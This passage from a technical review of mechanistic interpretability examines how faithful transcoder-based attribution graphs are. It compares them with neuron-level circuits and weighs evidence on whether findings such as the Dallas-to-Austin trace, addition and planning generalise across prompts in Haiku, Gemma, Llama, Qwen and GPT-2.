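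They argue that a graph explains the replacement model, so it explains the original only if the replacement is faithful. They take the usual standard of faithfulness to be matching outputs, but two different mechanisms that always give the same output in tests would both meet it. The readable parts of the transcoder might therefore correspond to nothing in the original. They compare the replacement to a model organism, such as a mouse studied to learn about humans. Conclusions about humans then depend on a similarity that studying the mouse can't itself establish.

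The argument is correct about matching outputs, and both toy models are examples of it. But it is wrong about the standard that Ameisen and colleagues use. They distinguish mechanistic faithfulness from accurate reconstruction, and test faithfulness by perturbing the model.

Šekrst and Geld recognise the importance of these interventions. Researchers replaced the Texas features with California features in the original Haiku, and it answered "Sacramento". A replacement that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that did not appear in the original. Šekrst and Geld think the interventions reduce the problem but do not remove it, because the features that the researchers manipulate still come from the transcoder.

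The problem remains in the Boolean network, where the CLT's graph can pass a test on the original network even though it leaves out the second step. Suppose a researcher tests the graph by suppressing the feature for (1, −1, 1, −1) in the original network. The values $e$ and $g$ disappear, the second layer no longer produces $i$, and the answer changes as the graph predicts. The omission shows up only under an intervention on the values between the layers, which the graph gives the researcher no reason to try.

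So interventions answer the objection well for steps that appear in the graph, since each step implies a prediction that can fail, but they are much less useful for detecting missing steps. The swap from Texas to California is strong evidence that Haiku can use a representation of the state to find the capital, but it wouldn't reveal an additional step between the state and the capital that the CLT had merged with another.

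### A language model with known parts

Researchers can check a transcoder directly if they know the right answer in advance. The toy networks allow this but don't process language. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small five-layer language model on simple children's stories, using MLPs that are sparse by design. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to its output on any token. The correct decomposition of that output is therefore known to be the sum of those eight neurons' contributions.

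These neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Given only a short description of a neuron, a language model could tell whether the neuron would be active on a new text 86.6% of the time. For neurons in an ordinary model with similar prediction quality, the accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer, giving both exactly 8,192 features and eight active ones. For each real neuron, they found the learned feature whose output vector was most similar to the neuron's and averaged the similarities:

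| | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.01 | 0.038 |
| Average cosine similarity to the true output vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |

The transcoder did better on both measures, even when the researchers changed the number of active features or the training method. This supports the decision to build attribution graphs on transcoders. But a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a transcoder's vectors closely match those of the MLP's neurons. This transcoder reproduced the MLP's output with an error of only 1%, yet the average cosine was 0.709, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. That average could include some neurons that the transcoder recovered well and others that it missed.

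The conditions were unusually favourable. The transcoder had the right number of features and the right sparsity, which nobody knows for an ordinary model. The sparse model's neurons were already meaningful units, so the transcoder did not have to separate concepts that share neurons. But the test covered one layer with a per-layer transcoder, so it doesn't measure how often a cross-layer transcoder skips a step. That would require a model with known steps across several layers.

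### Training the layers to be interchangeable

Jacobian matching compares how the two networks respond to small changes within one layer. Another approach checks whether the original model's later layers can work with the output of the replacement's earlier layers. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) added this requirement to training in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*.

Researchers studied how Qwen2.5-Math-7B changed when further training turned it into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning. At each of the 28 layers, they kept the old model's MLP and added a transcoder that learned only the difference between the old MLP and the new one.

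To compute the bridging loss, the training program runs the replacement up to some layer, passes its residual stream to the reasoning model's remaining layers, and compares the final predictions with the reasoning model's own. It also switches in the other direction, from the reasoning model to the replacement, and repeats both for every layer. Each of the 28 layers could come from either network, which gives 2²⁸ (about 268 million) possible combinations, but the bridging loss covers only those with a single switch.

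The replacement's predictions came close to the reasoning model's. These are the shares of tokens on which the most likely next token differed:

| Network compared with the reasoning model | Different top token |
|---|---|
| Old model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the old MLPs | 28.5% |
| With adapters, 0.1 active features per layer | 13.6% |
| With adapters, 10 active features per layer | 9.2% |
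| With MLPs fully retrained on the same data | 8.5% |

Leaving out the bridging loss gave the more important result for faithfulness. The error in the residual stream stayed low, but the reasoning model's predictions became much worse when Hu and colleagues replaced only some of its layers. As with error nodes, a small error can matter a lot if later layers are sensitive to its direction. With the bridging loss, replacing some of the layers always harmed predictions less than replacing all of them, so the replacement's later layers weren't correcting errors made by its earlier ones.

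This is stricter than matching each layer's output, but a layer could meet the requirement and still compute its result differently internally, as the memorising feature does on $p$. The task was also easier than Anthropic's. The adapters needed few active features because the old MLPs stayed in place and did most of the computation, and those MLPs are as hard to interpret as before.

Hu and colleagues checked one finding in the reasoning model itself. They used attribution graphs to trace words of hesitation, such as "wait", to about 5,600 features. Removing these features from the adapters shortened the responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the original reasoning model also shortened its responses and slightly reduced their accuracy.

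## What the trained dictionary adds over the model's own neurons

Researchers can build an attribution graph from a language model's own neurons without training a dictionary. The neurons also can't compute an MLP's output by a different route, as a dictionary might, because they are the MLP. A trained dictionary is worth using only if its graphs are easier to read or explain more of the output. The result of that comparison depends a good deal on how researchers select the neurons.

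### Cross-layer, per-layer and untrained units

Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and with the model's own neurons, which they made sparse by setting every activation below a threshold to zero. They measured reconstruction error, the number of active units per token, and interpretability, which they estimated with two tests that use a language model. CLTs did better than PLTs on all of these measures, and both did much better than neurons at every threshold they tried.

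CLTs also gave shorter paths than PLTs. On the analogy prompt about capitals, for example, paths averaged 2.3 steps with CLTs and 3.7 with PLTs. These averages probably understate the difference, because they cover only influence that leads back to a token. A long path is more likely to hit an error node and drop out of the average, and PLT graphs lose more influence this way. But some CLT paths may be short because the CLT skipped a real step.

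Both sets of transcoders had 10 million features, which favours the CLT because each of its features has a decoder for every later layer. For the 18-layer model, this gives the CLT five times as many parameters as the PLTs.

Ameisen and colleagues report that with equal training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others. They attribute this to CLTs needing far fewer features in total to reach a given quality. Their training code also ran the decoders of inactive features, and skipping those would save more compute for CLTs than for PLTs. They conclude that CLTs use compute at least as efficiently as PLTs. This comparison covers only computation, and CLTs also send much more data between chips during training. They expect that other groups could find interesting results with PLTs, or even with raw neurons.

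### Choosing neurons by their effect

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), from Stanford and the research organisation Transluce, argue that earlier comparisons underrated neurons. They note that Anthropic's team selected neurons by how active they were, and never reported the simplest test, which is to run the same tracing method with neurons in place of the CLT. A threshold on activation discards a weakly active neuron even if the output depends on it, so Arora and colleagues instead ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the output. They made two changes to the usual procedure.

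The first change was to use the activations of each MLP's neurons instead of the MLP's outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each MLP has 14,336 neurons, and a matrix called the down-projection mixes their activations into the 4,096 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Earlier circuit studies had used those 4,096 outputs as their neuron baseline. But the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, before the mixing, so a single neuron is more likely to have a role of its own than a single output. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

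The second change concerns how to score a neuron. Earlier work mostly used integrated gradients, which moves an activation step by step from a baseline to its real value and averages the gradient along the way. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which needs one backward pass where their version of integrated gradients needed ten. RelP freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators, as attribution graphs do, along with part of each MLP's nonlinearity. For a normal prompt $x$ and a counterfactual prompt $x'$, the score of neuron $v$ is

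$$\text{RelP}(v) = \left(v(x) - v(x')\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $m$ is the quantity to explain, such as a logit difference.

Llama's MLPs are gated, so freezing doesn't make them fully linear. Each neuron still multiplies two weighted sums of the residual stream, the gate value $g$ and the up value $u$. With a frozen factor $s$, the activation is $s \cdot g \cdot u$. If $s$ is 1, $g$ is 3 and $u$ is 2, the activation is 6. Multiplying each input by its gradient credits 6 to $g$ and 6 to $u$, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradient at each such multiplication, so the credits add up to 6.

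### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested the method on four sentence templates in which a verb must agree with its subject. In one pair of prompts, the model should prefer "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". For each template, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it. In the test, they ran the model with only the circuit intact, then with only the circuit ablated. With a perfect circuit, the first run keeps the full logit difference between the two verb forms and the second keeps none of it.

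With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, about as good as circuits of the same size made from sparse autoencoder features. With integrated gradients, the neurons had been somewhat worse than the features. The result also held when the search used no counterfactual prompts. On two Gemma 2 models, the neurons were competitive with autoencoder features.

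Subject-verb agreement in fixed templates is a simple task, and a few neurons that track whether the subject is plural could account for much of the model's performance on it. The circuit's edges were also less sparse than its neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to recover over 80% of the logit difference. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

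Transcoders also have the advantage that the connection between two features through the residual stream has a fixed strength, which a neuron graph lacks. A gated neuron multiplies two values computed from its input, so the effect of each depends on the other. RelP gives a connection strength for one prompt, but the strength may differ on another.

### The Dallas question, traced through neurons

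Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas case study from Anthropic's companion paper, using the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the 257 neurons whose scores were at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely tokens. They then picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups that Anthropic had found with a CLT: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

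Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". With the Texas neurons suppressed, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

The replication suggests that the two-step account doesn't depend on a CLT. However, the researchers knew which six groups to look for and chose the 23 neurons by hand. Some of the neurons also fit their group names loosely. Of the two "Dallas" neurons, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, and one of the "say Austin" neurons is for words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues did not run a CLT on Llama, so the two accounts describe different models. All of their measured comparisons with trained dictionaries used sparse autoencoders.

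### Transcoder features that match a neuron

If neurons work this well, a transcoder may be learning many of them again. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested this by comparing weights. A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the researchers count each neuron as two units. When a neuron is strongly active, it responds mainly to one direction in the residual stream:

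$$w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}} \ \text{ if } u > 0, \qquad w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}} \ \text{ if } u < 0$$

Here $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{gate}}$ are the neuron's two input weight vectors. A transcoder feature counts as a "neuron feature" if its encoder vector is similar to either one and its decoder vector is similar to the same neuron's output vector. Both cosine similarities must exceed 0.6, or 0.7 in the stricter version.

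These are some of the results at a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, using the 0.6 threshold:

| Language model | Transcoder | Neuron features in the dictionary | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | per-layer | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | per-layer | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | per-layer | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | per-layer | 11.8% | 57.7% |
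| Llama 3.1 8B | per-layer | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | cross-layer | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | cross-layer | 13.0% | 38.0% |

The last column is much higher because neuron features are active, on average, more than ten times as often as the others. The increase across the Gemma 3 models is partly due to the fixed dictionary size, since the 27B model has about three times as many neurons per layer as the 1B model but its transcoder has no more features.

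The share of activations that come from neuron features depends on the threshold and the layer. With the 0.7 threshold and an average over the second half of each model, the share is between 14% and 59% in 13 open transcoders, and the figure for Gemma 3 27B drops from 82.8% to 55%. Even 0.7 is a loose match, since it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. But the threshold isn't arbitrary, because in most of the transcoders the neuron features form a separate cluster, with few features between it and the rest.

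The match also appears in attribution graphs. After pruning to the 25 most influential features per token, 72% of the nodes in the last third of Gemma 3 27B were neuron features, compared with 15% in the first third. So transcoder features in late layers are often close to single neurons, while most of those in early layers have no close match among the model's neurons.

An arithmetic example makes it harder to dismiss the features that don't closely match a neuron. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and switching them off reduced accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found 87 related features in a transcoder for that layer. Of these, 63 closely matched a neuron's output vector, and removing them reduced accuracy to 75.2%. The paper describes the other 24 as artefacts of training because removing only them had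 no noticeable effect. But removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%, far below 75.2%, so the 24 seem to carry information that matters once the others are gone.

### Reconstructing a layer and replacing the model

The same study distinguishes two ways to judge a replacement. Reconstruction measures how closely it matches each MLP's output, as the share of variance left unexplained. Replacement measures how much the model's predictions change, in KL divergence, when the replacements run in place of the MLPs. A replacement can do well on one measure and badly on the other because some errors in an MLP's output hardly affect the predictions.

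The researchers first kept only the most active neurons in each layer, typically 32 to 128 per token, and set the others to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, this method did badly on both measures. Unexplained variance was above 100%, which is worse than always predicting the average output. This agrees with what Ameisen and colleagues found for thresholded neurons.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* then trained one linear correction per layer, which multiplies the output of the remaining neurons by a matrix. With this correction, the KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, while the unexplained variance stayed substantially higher. The pattern held on other models. For Gemma 3 4B, the matrix has about 6.6 million entries per layer, roughly 200 times fewer than the weights of a transcoder with 262,144 features. Adding further terms to the correction improved reconstruction but not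 the predictions. The paper concludes that some of what transcoders learn does not affect the model's behaviour.

Another experiment in the study supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a transcoder in which each feature belongs to one neuron and can be active only when that neuron is among the most active. This restriction raised the unexplained variance by only 2.6 percentage points. The restricted transcoder also predicted slightly better than one that only started training from the neurons' directions, although its reconstruction was worse.

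The comparison between corrected neurons and transcoders isn't entirely fair, because the correction's training loss included the KL divergence, while transcoders are normally trained only for reconstruction and sparsity. Lindsey and colleagues considerably lowered the KL divergence of their GPT-2 transcoders by also training on the final predictions, so transcoders with the same extra training might perform as well as the corrected neurons. The correction also changes what each neuron writes to the residual stream, so the corrected MLP is no longer purely the model's own.

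Better predictions did not always mean better graphs either. With 10 to 100 active units per token, graphs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open set of transcoders, had higher replacement scores than neuron graphs, but graphs from the TopK transcoders did not. A graph with a readable number of nodes can therefore trace more of the output back to the input tokens if it is built from a good dictionary than if it is built from neurons chosen by activation.

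### Which units are easier to label

Neurons are easiest to label when they are strongly active. In one test, a language model read ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then judged which unit a new passage belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the passages with the highest activations, but noticeably worse when it sampled passages from the whole range of activations. A label based on a neuron's strongest examples may therefore be wrong on a prompt where the neuron is only moderately active.

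Many specific concepts also have no single neuron that represents them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security". For each phrase, the researchers picked the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected it, then checked whether the example of ordinary text that activated each one most strongly contained the phrase. On Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the features and none of the neurons, though the neurons could still help detect the phrases.

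How a transcoder is trained also affects how many of the phrases have a matching feature. On Qwen3-4B, the share was 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder and 21.7% for a version that learned broad features before narrow ones.

A trained dictionary can combine several ambiguous neurons into one feature with a clear label. For example, when a prompt asks for the translation of the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B respond to the Russian word. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder had two features whose strongest examples were all the word "red". The decoder vector of one had a cosine of 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. A dictionary doesn't always provide this benefit, because on the same prompt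 the Gemma Scope transcoder gave only features that matched single neurons.

Newer models may need dictionaries less. Mixture-of-experts models divide each MLP into many small ones and use only a few for each token, which gives them far more neurons. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons per layer, so a typical transcoder with 262,144 features would have only about two features per neuron. When the researchers trained one on a single layer, it had features for only about a quarter of the neurons. They advise against using transcoders on such models, but a test on one layer is limited support for such a broad recommendation.

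### Little of this evidence concerns cross-layer transcoders

Most of the case for neurons comes from comparisons with autoencoders and PLTs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* lists two small CLTs among its models but describes its main results as limited to PLTs. In a preliminary check of the two CLTs, the more a feature resembled a neuron, the less it wrote to later layers, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. The researchers take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the original model's computation.

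A feature that correctly describes a signal repeated over several layers will probably still resemble no single neuron, because each neuron writes only to the MLP output of its own layer. The correlation alone isn't enough to distinguish such a feature from one that skips a real step.

CLTs did far better than neurons in the tests by Ameisen and colleagues, but those tests included only neurons chosen by activation. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the output but did not compare them with a CLT. CLTs and neurons chosen by effect have not yet been compared on the same model and prompts, with the same number of nodes in each graph. Open CLTs exist for Gemma 2 2B, one of the models Arora and colleagues used, so an outside group could make this comparison without training a new dictionary.

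## From one prompt to many

An attribution graph explains one prompt, and usually one token of the answer. Researchers often want to claim more than that. The prompt about Dallas, for example, could lead to claims of three different breadths:

| How far it reaches | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This prompt | Haiku went from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas | a graph and interventions on this prompt |
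| Similar prompts | Haiku usually finds a state's capital by way of the state | the same tests on many prompts chosen in advance, with the failures counted |
| Any text | Texas features raise "say Austin" features wherever both are active | a connection that doesn't depend on the prompt, and evidence that the model uses it |

Ameisen and colleagues say the ideal result of circuit research is a diagram whose units and connections are valid on any input. They say their own graphs are valid only locally. Researchers have tried to get closer to that ideal by reading connections directly from the transcoder's weights and by tracing whole families of prompts.

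### Connections that stay the same on every prompt

Part of the connection between two features never changes. If a source feature $s$ writes to the residual stream and a target feature $t$ reads from it later at the same token position, the strength of this direct link depends only on trained weights. For a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), this virtual weight is

$$V_{st} = \left(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

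In the earlier example with features in layers 3 and 6, the virtual weight is 0.6 on every prompt, and only the source feature's activation varies.

Virtual weights leave out everything that travels through attention heads. The word "Dallas" and the end of the prompt are at different positions, so no virtual weight describes how information gets from one to the other. A researcher could compute a separate weight for each head, but would still need to know when that head attends to the right word. Weights for single heads would also miss effects that pass through several heads in turn.

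### Features that never meet

A bigger problem is interference. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, which form nearly 50 trillion pairs. The features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors can't all be at right angles. Almost every pair therefore has some virtual weight. The weight can be large even if the two features are never active on the same text, in which case it has no effect on what the model does in practice.

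Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of its strongest virtual weights connected it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. A few made sense, such as one from a feature for ultimate frisbee.

Their correction takes into account how often two features are active together. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

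$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's activation. A simpler version gives equal weight to every token on which the target is active. Ameisen and colleagues prefer to weight by activation because a weakly active feature is often responding to something unrelated.

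Suppose the sample has only four tokens, and the game feature has activations of 4, 2, 0 and 0 on them. These are the results for four invented sources:

| Source | Its activations | Virtual weight | Fraction | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Tax law | 0, 0, 5, 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppressor | 0, 0, 0, 3 | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always active | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0.06 | 20 | 1.2 |

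For the sport feature, the fraction is (4 × 3 + 2 × 0) / (4 + 2) = 2. The tax feature has a larger virtual weight but is never active together with the game feature, so TWERA correctly removes it.

TWERA also removes the suppressor, which is a mistake. On the fourth token, the suppressor lowers the game feature's input by 9, and this may be the only reason the game feature is off. But a feature that always switches another off is never active at the same time as its target, so TWERA can't distinguish it from the tax feature. A suppressor that only weakened its target would still get a negative TWERA. TWERA therefore misses inhibition when it is strong enough to switch the target off completely, as with the inhibition that keeps Haiku's "can't answer" features off.

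The always-active feature shows another fault. It gets the highest score despite its tiny virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues found many connections like this, with extremely small virtual weights but strong TWERA values. So the correction filters out interference but also changes which of the remaining connections look important. It also makes the result depend on the sample of text, so TWERA is less general than the virtual weights it starts from.

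Even so, the corrected list for the game feature was much easier to interpret. It kept the frisbee feature and dropped many unrelated ones. In the companion paper, the prompt-independent weights showed that a general feature for harmful requests gets its input from features for many specific kinds of harm. But Ameisen and colleagues found most connections of this kind hard to understand.

### Ten thousand sums

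Addition is the main exception. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b between 0 and 99. They kept only the features that were active on at least ten prompts and looked at the virtual weights between those features.

Most of the connections made sense and followed the steps seen for 36+59. Features for individual numbers feed "lookup table" features for particular combinations, which feed features for properties of the sum. For example, a feature that promotes answers ending in 5 gets input from the features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on. The virtual weights show all of these combinations, while the graph for 36+59 contained only one. Almost no features before the very last layers represent the complete answer.

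Ameisen and colleagues can also explain why the lookup step has to exist. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one part that depends on the first number and one part that depends on the second. If $h(a,b)$ is that input, then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need a positive input on both 1+4 and 2+3. Those two inputs add up to the same total as the inputs on 1+3 and 2+4, so at least one of the latter would also be positive, and the feature would respond to that pair too. No feature can therefore detect a sum in one step from features for the separate numbers. This argument covers every pair of numbers, not just those in a sample of prompts.

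Addition is a narrow domain, which gave the analysis several advantages that few other behaviours would all provide. Most of the interference disappeared because features that never take part in addition dropped out. For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues published the connections among 2,931 features, which form about 4 million pairs instead of nearly 50 trillion. The domain is also small enough to check every label completely. And much of the calculation takes place at the "=" sign, where the features can pass information directly through the residual stream.

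All 10,000 addition prompts share one template, so they don't show whether Haiku adds the same way in the middle of a story. The virtual weights also belong to the CLT rather than to Haiku. The account of addition is therefore well supported as a description of the CLT on all these sums, but the causal evidence for Haiku itself comes from far fewer, including 36+59 in the interventions described earlier.

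### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

The other approach is to trace many similar prompts and look for what their graphs share. This can fail at the first step, because different features may represent the same concept on different prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No CLT feature was active on all twelve, as a general "say during" feature would be, and each was active on only some of them. This is feature splitting, the tendency noted earlier for larger CLTs to have narrower features. Each feature may represent a different kind of context in which "during" is the right word.

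Researchers usually deal with splitting by grouping the features into a supernode on each prompt. But the "say during" group might contain features A and B on one prompt, B and C on another, and C and D on a third. The diagrams for the first and third prompts would then look the same even though their groups share no features. The model might have one mechanism that the CLT has split across several features, or it might have several mechanisms. The shared label doesn't show which is true, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that supernodes make it difficult to study how well a mechanism generalises.

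A related problem, feature absorption, causes general features to miss some of the cases they would be expected to cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities other than New York and Los Angeles, which have their own more specific features. Someone who found this feature in a graph about Dallas would expect to see it in a graph about New York, but it wouldn't be there.

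Moving features between prompts is a better test than comparing labels. Lindsey and colleagues did this in two of the experiments described earlier, taking the California features from a prompt about Oakland and the "green" feature from a different poem. Both interventions worked, so these features have much the same effect on more than one prompt, whether or not they would appear in both graphs.

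### How much two graphs have in common

Birardi and Paulo measured the overlap between graphs for Gemma-2-2B on a larger scale. Their sample had 97 entities, including the 50 US states, from the four domains in which they tested swaps. They counted the features shared by two graphs as a fraction of all the features in either. They also checked how often a shared feature landed in the same supernode in both graphs:

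| Domain | Overlap | Early layers | Late layers | Shared features in the same supernode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.293 | 76.6% |
| Authors of books | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.184 | 47.5% |
| Founders of companies | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.164 | 65.2% |
| First names of painters | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.212 | 71.0% |

If two graphs have 200 features each, an overlap of 0.465 means they share about 127. The overlap was well above chance in every domain. It was lower in the late layers, where features tend to be specific to the answer.

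These figures probably measure the overlap between questions about different entities, although Birardi and Paulo present them as the overlap between different wordings of the same question. Their table has 1,225 pairs for the states, exactly the number that 50 states can form, and the other domains fit the same pattern. If this reading is right, the figures show that the model uses much of the same machinery for questions with the same wording, but not that a graph would still hold if its prompt were paraphrased. This is a serious gap, because the circuits in Wu and colleagues' study overlapped little between templates.

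The comparison also shows that a label based on one prompt can be too narrow. The graphs for Dallas and Oakland share 148 features. Of these, 119 have the same label in both graphs and account for about half of the total influence. The other 29 have different labels, and 15 of those are labeled "say Austin" in the Dallas graph and "say Sacramento" in the Oakland graph. These 15 features can't be specific to Austin, as the Dallas graph alone would suggest. They may promote state capitals in general, with other features determining which one.

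Dallas and Oakland, the best-known example of a mechanism that carries over from one prompt to another, are also an unusually similar pair. Their overlap is about 0.56, which Birardi and Paulo put at roughly the 93rd percentile among pairs of states.

The swaps showed a similar pattern. Most states worked as the starting point, but Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska hardly ever worked as the target. Birardi and Paulo suggest that Gemma gives these states' capitals a low probability and often fails to name them even without an intervention. A claim about how the model finds capitals should probably cover only those it can reliably name.

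Studies of this size need automation. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced researcher takes about two hours to read one graph, so reading 100 graphs would take five working weeks. Their program takes 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on one GPU. Its rules don't work on every kind of prompt. They gave incoherent results on a French prompt until Birardi and Paulo added a list of common French function words.

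### Planning across a whole dataset

Hanna and Ameisen used five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to test the general claim that language models plan ahead. They used per-layer transcoders, so their results don't depend on cross-layer connections.

They first defined planning as requiring both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model's internal representation of a later word causes it to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to choose earlier words that fit. Being able to predict the later word from the model's activity isn't enough, because a model that always counted 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass that test without planning.

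The main task was choosing between "a" and "an" before a word like "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen computed a graph for every example in the dataset and used the automatic rule described earlier to find planning features. The largest model usually chose "an" correctly, while the two smallest always chose "a". When a model got "an" right, a larger share of the graph's influence ran through the planning features than when it got "an" wrong.

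Interventions on the planning features supported the graphs. Setting these features to zero made models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five greatly improved performance on examples the models had got wrong, while multiplying random features did not help. Changing the planning features in either way had little effect on examples where the answer was "a", perhaps because models choose "a" by default and need planning only to override it.

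Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether planning features act through the intermediate features shown in their graphs. In their diagrams, the "accountant" features activate "say an" features, which promote "an", but "accountant" might also promote "an" directly. When they changed the planning features and held all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker. This means that much of the effect passes through other features, as the graphs indicate. Because the test used a dataset rather than one well-chosen sentence, it can support a claim about similar prompts.

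The account did not extend far beyond this task. The models also seemed to plan when choosing between "is" and "are", but the results for the Spanish articles "el" and "la" were less successful. For poetry, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first lines of 985 couplets to complete and traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model. In the larger models, features near the end of the second line cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme.

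Replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in about 40% of cases for the larger models, which normally rhyme correctly about 60% of the time. It also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, but these words did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach. The models therefore planned forward but showed little sign of planning backward. The stronger form of planning suggested by Haiku's "rabbit" poem doesn't seem to extend to open models of this size.

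Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have piecemeal planning abilities, not one circuit for all planning tasks. The graphs often have the same outline, with features for a planned word activating features that prepare for it. But a model can use this mechanism to choose "an" without using it to write couplets.

### The greater-than task, analysed in two ways

Attribution graphs can be compared directly with task-specific analysis when both have been used on the same behaviour. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. They combined results from many prompts and found neurons that together raise the probability of later years and lower that of earlier ones.

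Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes the test mentioned earlier, a search for the same mechanism with a CLT. The researchers trained a CLT with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 small and drew a graph for the 1711 sentence alone. For each of the ten most likely answers, they took the 16 features with the strongest direct edges. Then they ran about 100 versions of the sentence with different starting years and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered every possible answer.

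These are some of the features they found:

| Starting years that activate it | Answers it raises | Answers it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| nearly all | above 12, and most strongly above 60 | below 12 |
| 06 to 14 | about 10 to 30 | above 30 |
| 11 only | around 11 | – |
| below 27 | low numbers | high numbers |
| odd years | even numbers | odd numbers |

The two methods broadly agree. Several of the most influential features favour larger numbers, and plots of their effects look somewhat like the plots for the neurons. The CLT also revealed these features without the laborious experiments of the original study.

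The details differ a good deal. The neurons' effects depend on the starting year, as the task requires, but the first feature in the table hardly takes it into account, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. The other prompts show that this feature mostly promotes large numbers, although it looks like a greater-than feature on the 1711 prompt. Other features are so narrow that they look like entries in a lookup table. The feature for starting years below 27 promotes low numbers, which works against the task, yet it ranked 14th of 137 in influence. The feature for odd years is most active in phrases such as "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites more generally.

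Some of this probably comes from choosing features on a single prompt. A feature that is active only for 11 could get into the analysis because the prompt contained 1711. Goodfire expects that prompts with other starting years would activate similarly narrow features, and suggests that combining scores over several prompts might remove distracting features and give a cleaner circuit. That would again require a set of prompts chosen for a task, at least for this step.

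The comparison can't show which account is closer to how GPT-2 works. Goodfire selected the clearest features by hand and calculated their effects from the CLT's weights, without perturbing the original model. The narrow features could be real parts of the mechanism that the neuron study averaged away, or they could be a by-product of training the CLT to be sparse. A simple first test would be to suppress the feature for 11 in GPT-2 and check the answers for 1711 and 1712.

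### What the success rate measures

The earlier figure of satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts is only a rough estimate by Lindsey and colleagues. It also depends on the prompts they tried, which were not a random sample of what people ask Haiku.

The figure of a quarter describes how often researchers learned something from a graph, not how accurate the method is. Some convincing graphs could fail an intervention, and some that are too tangled to read could be accurate.

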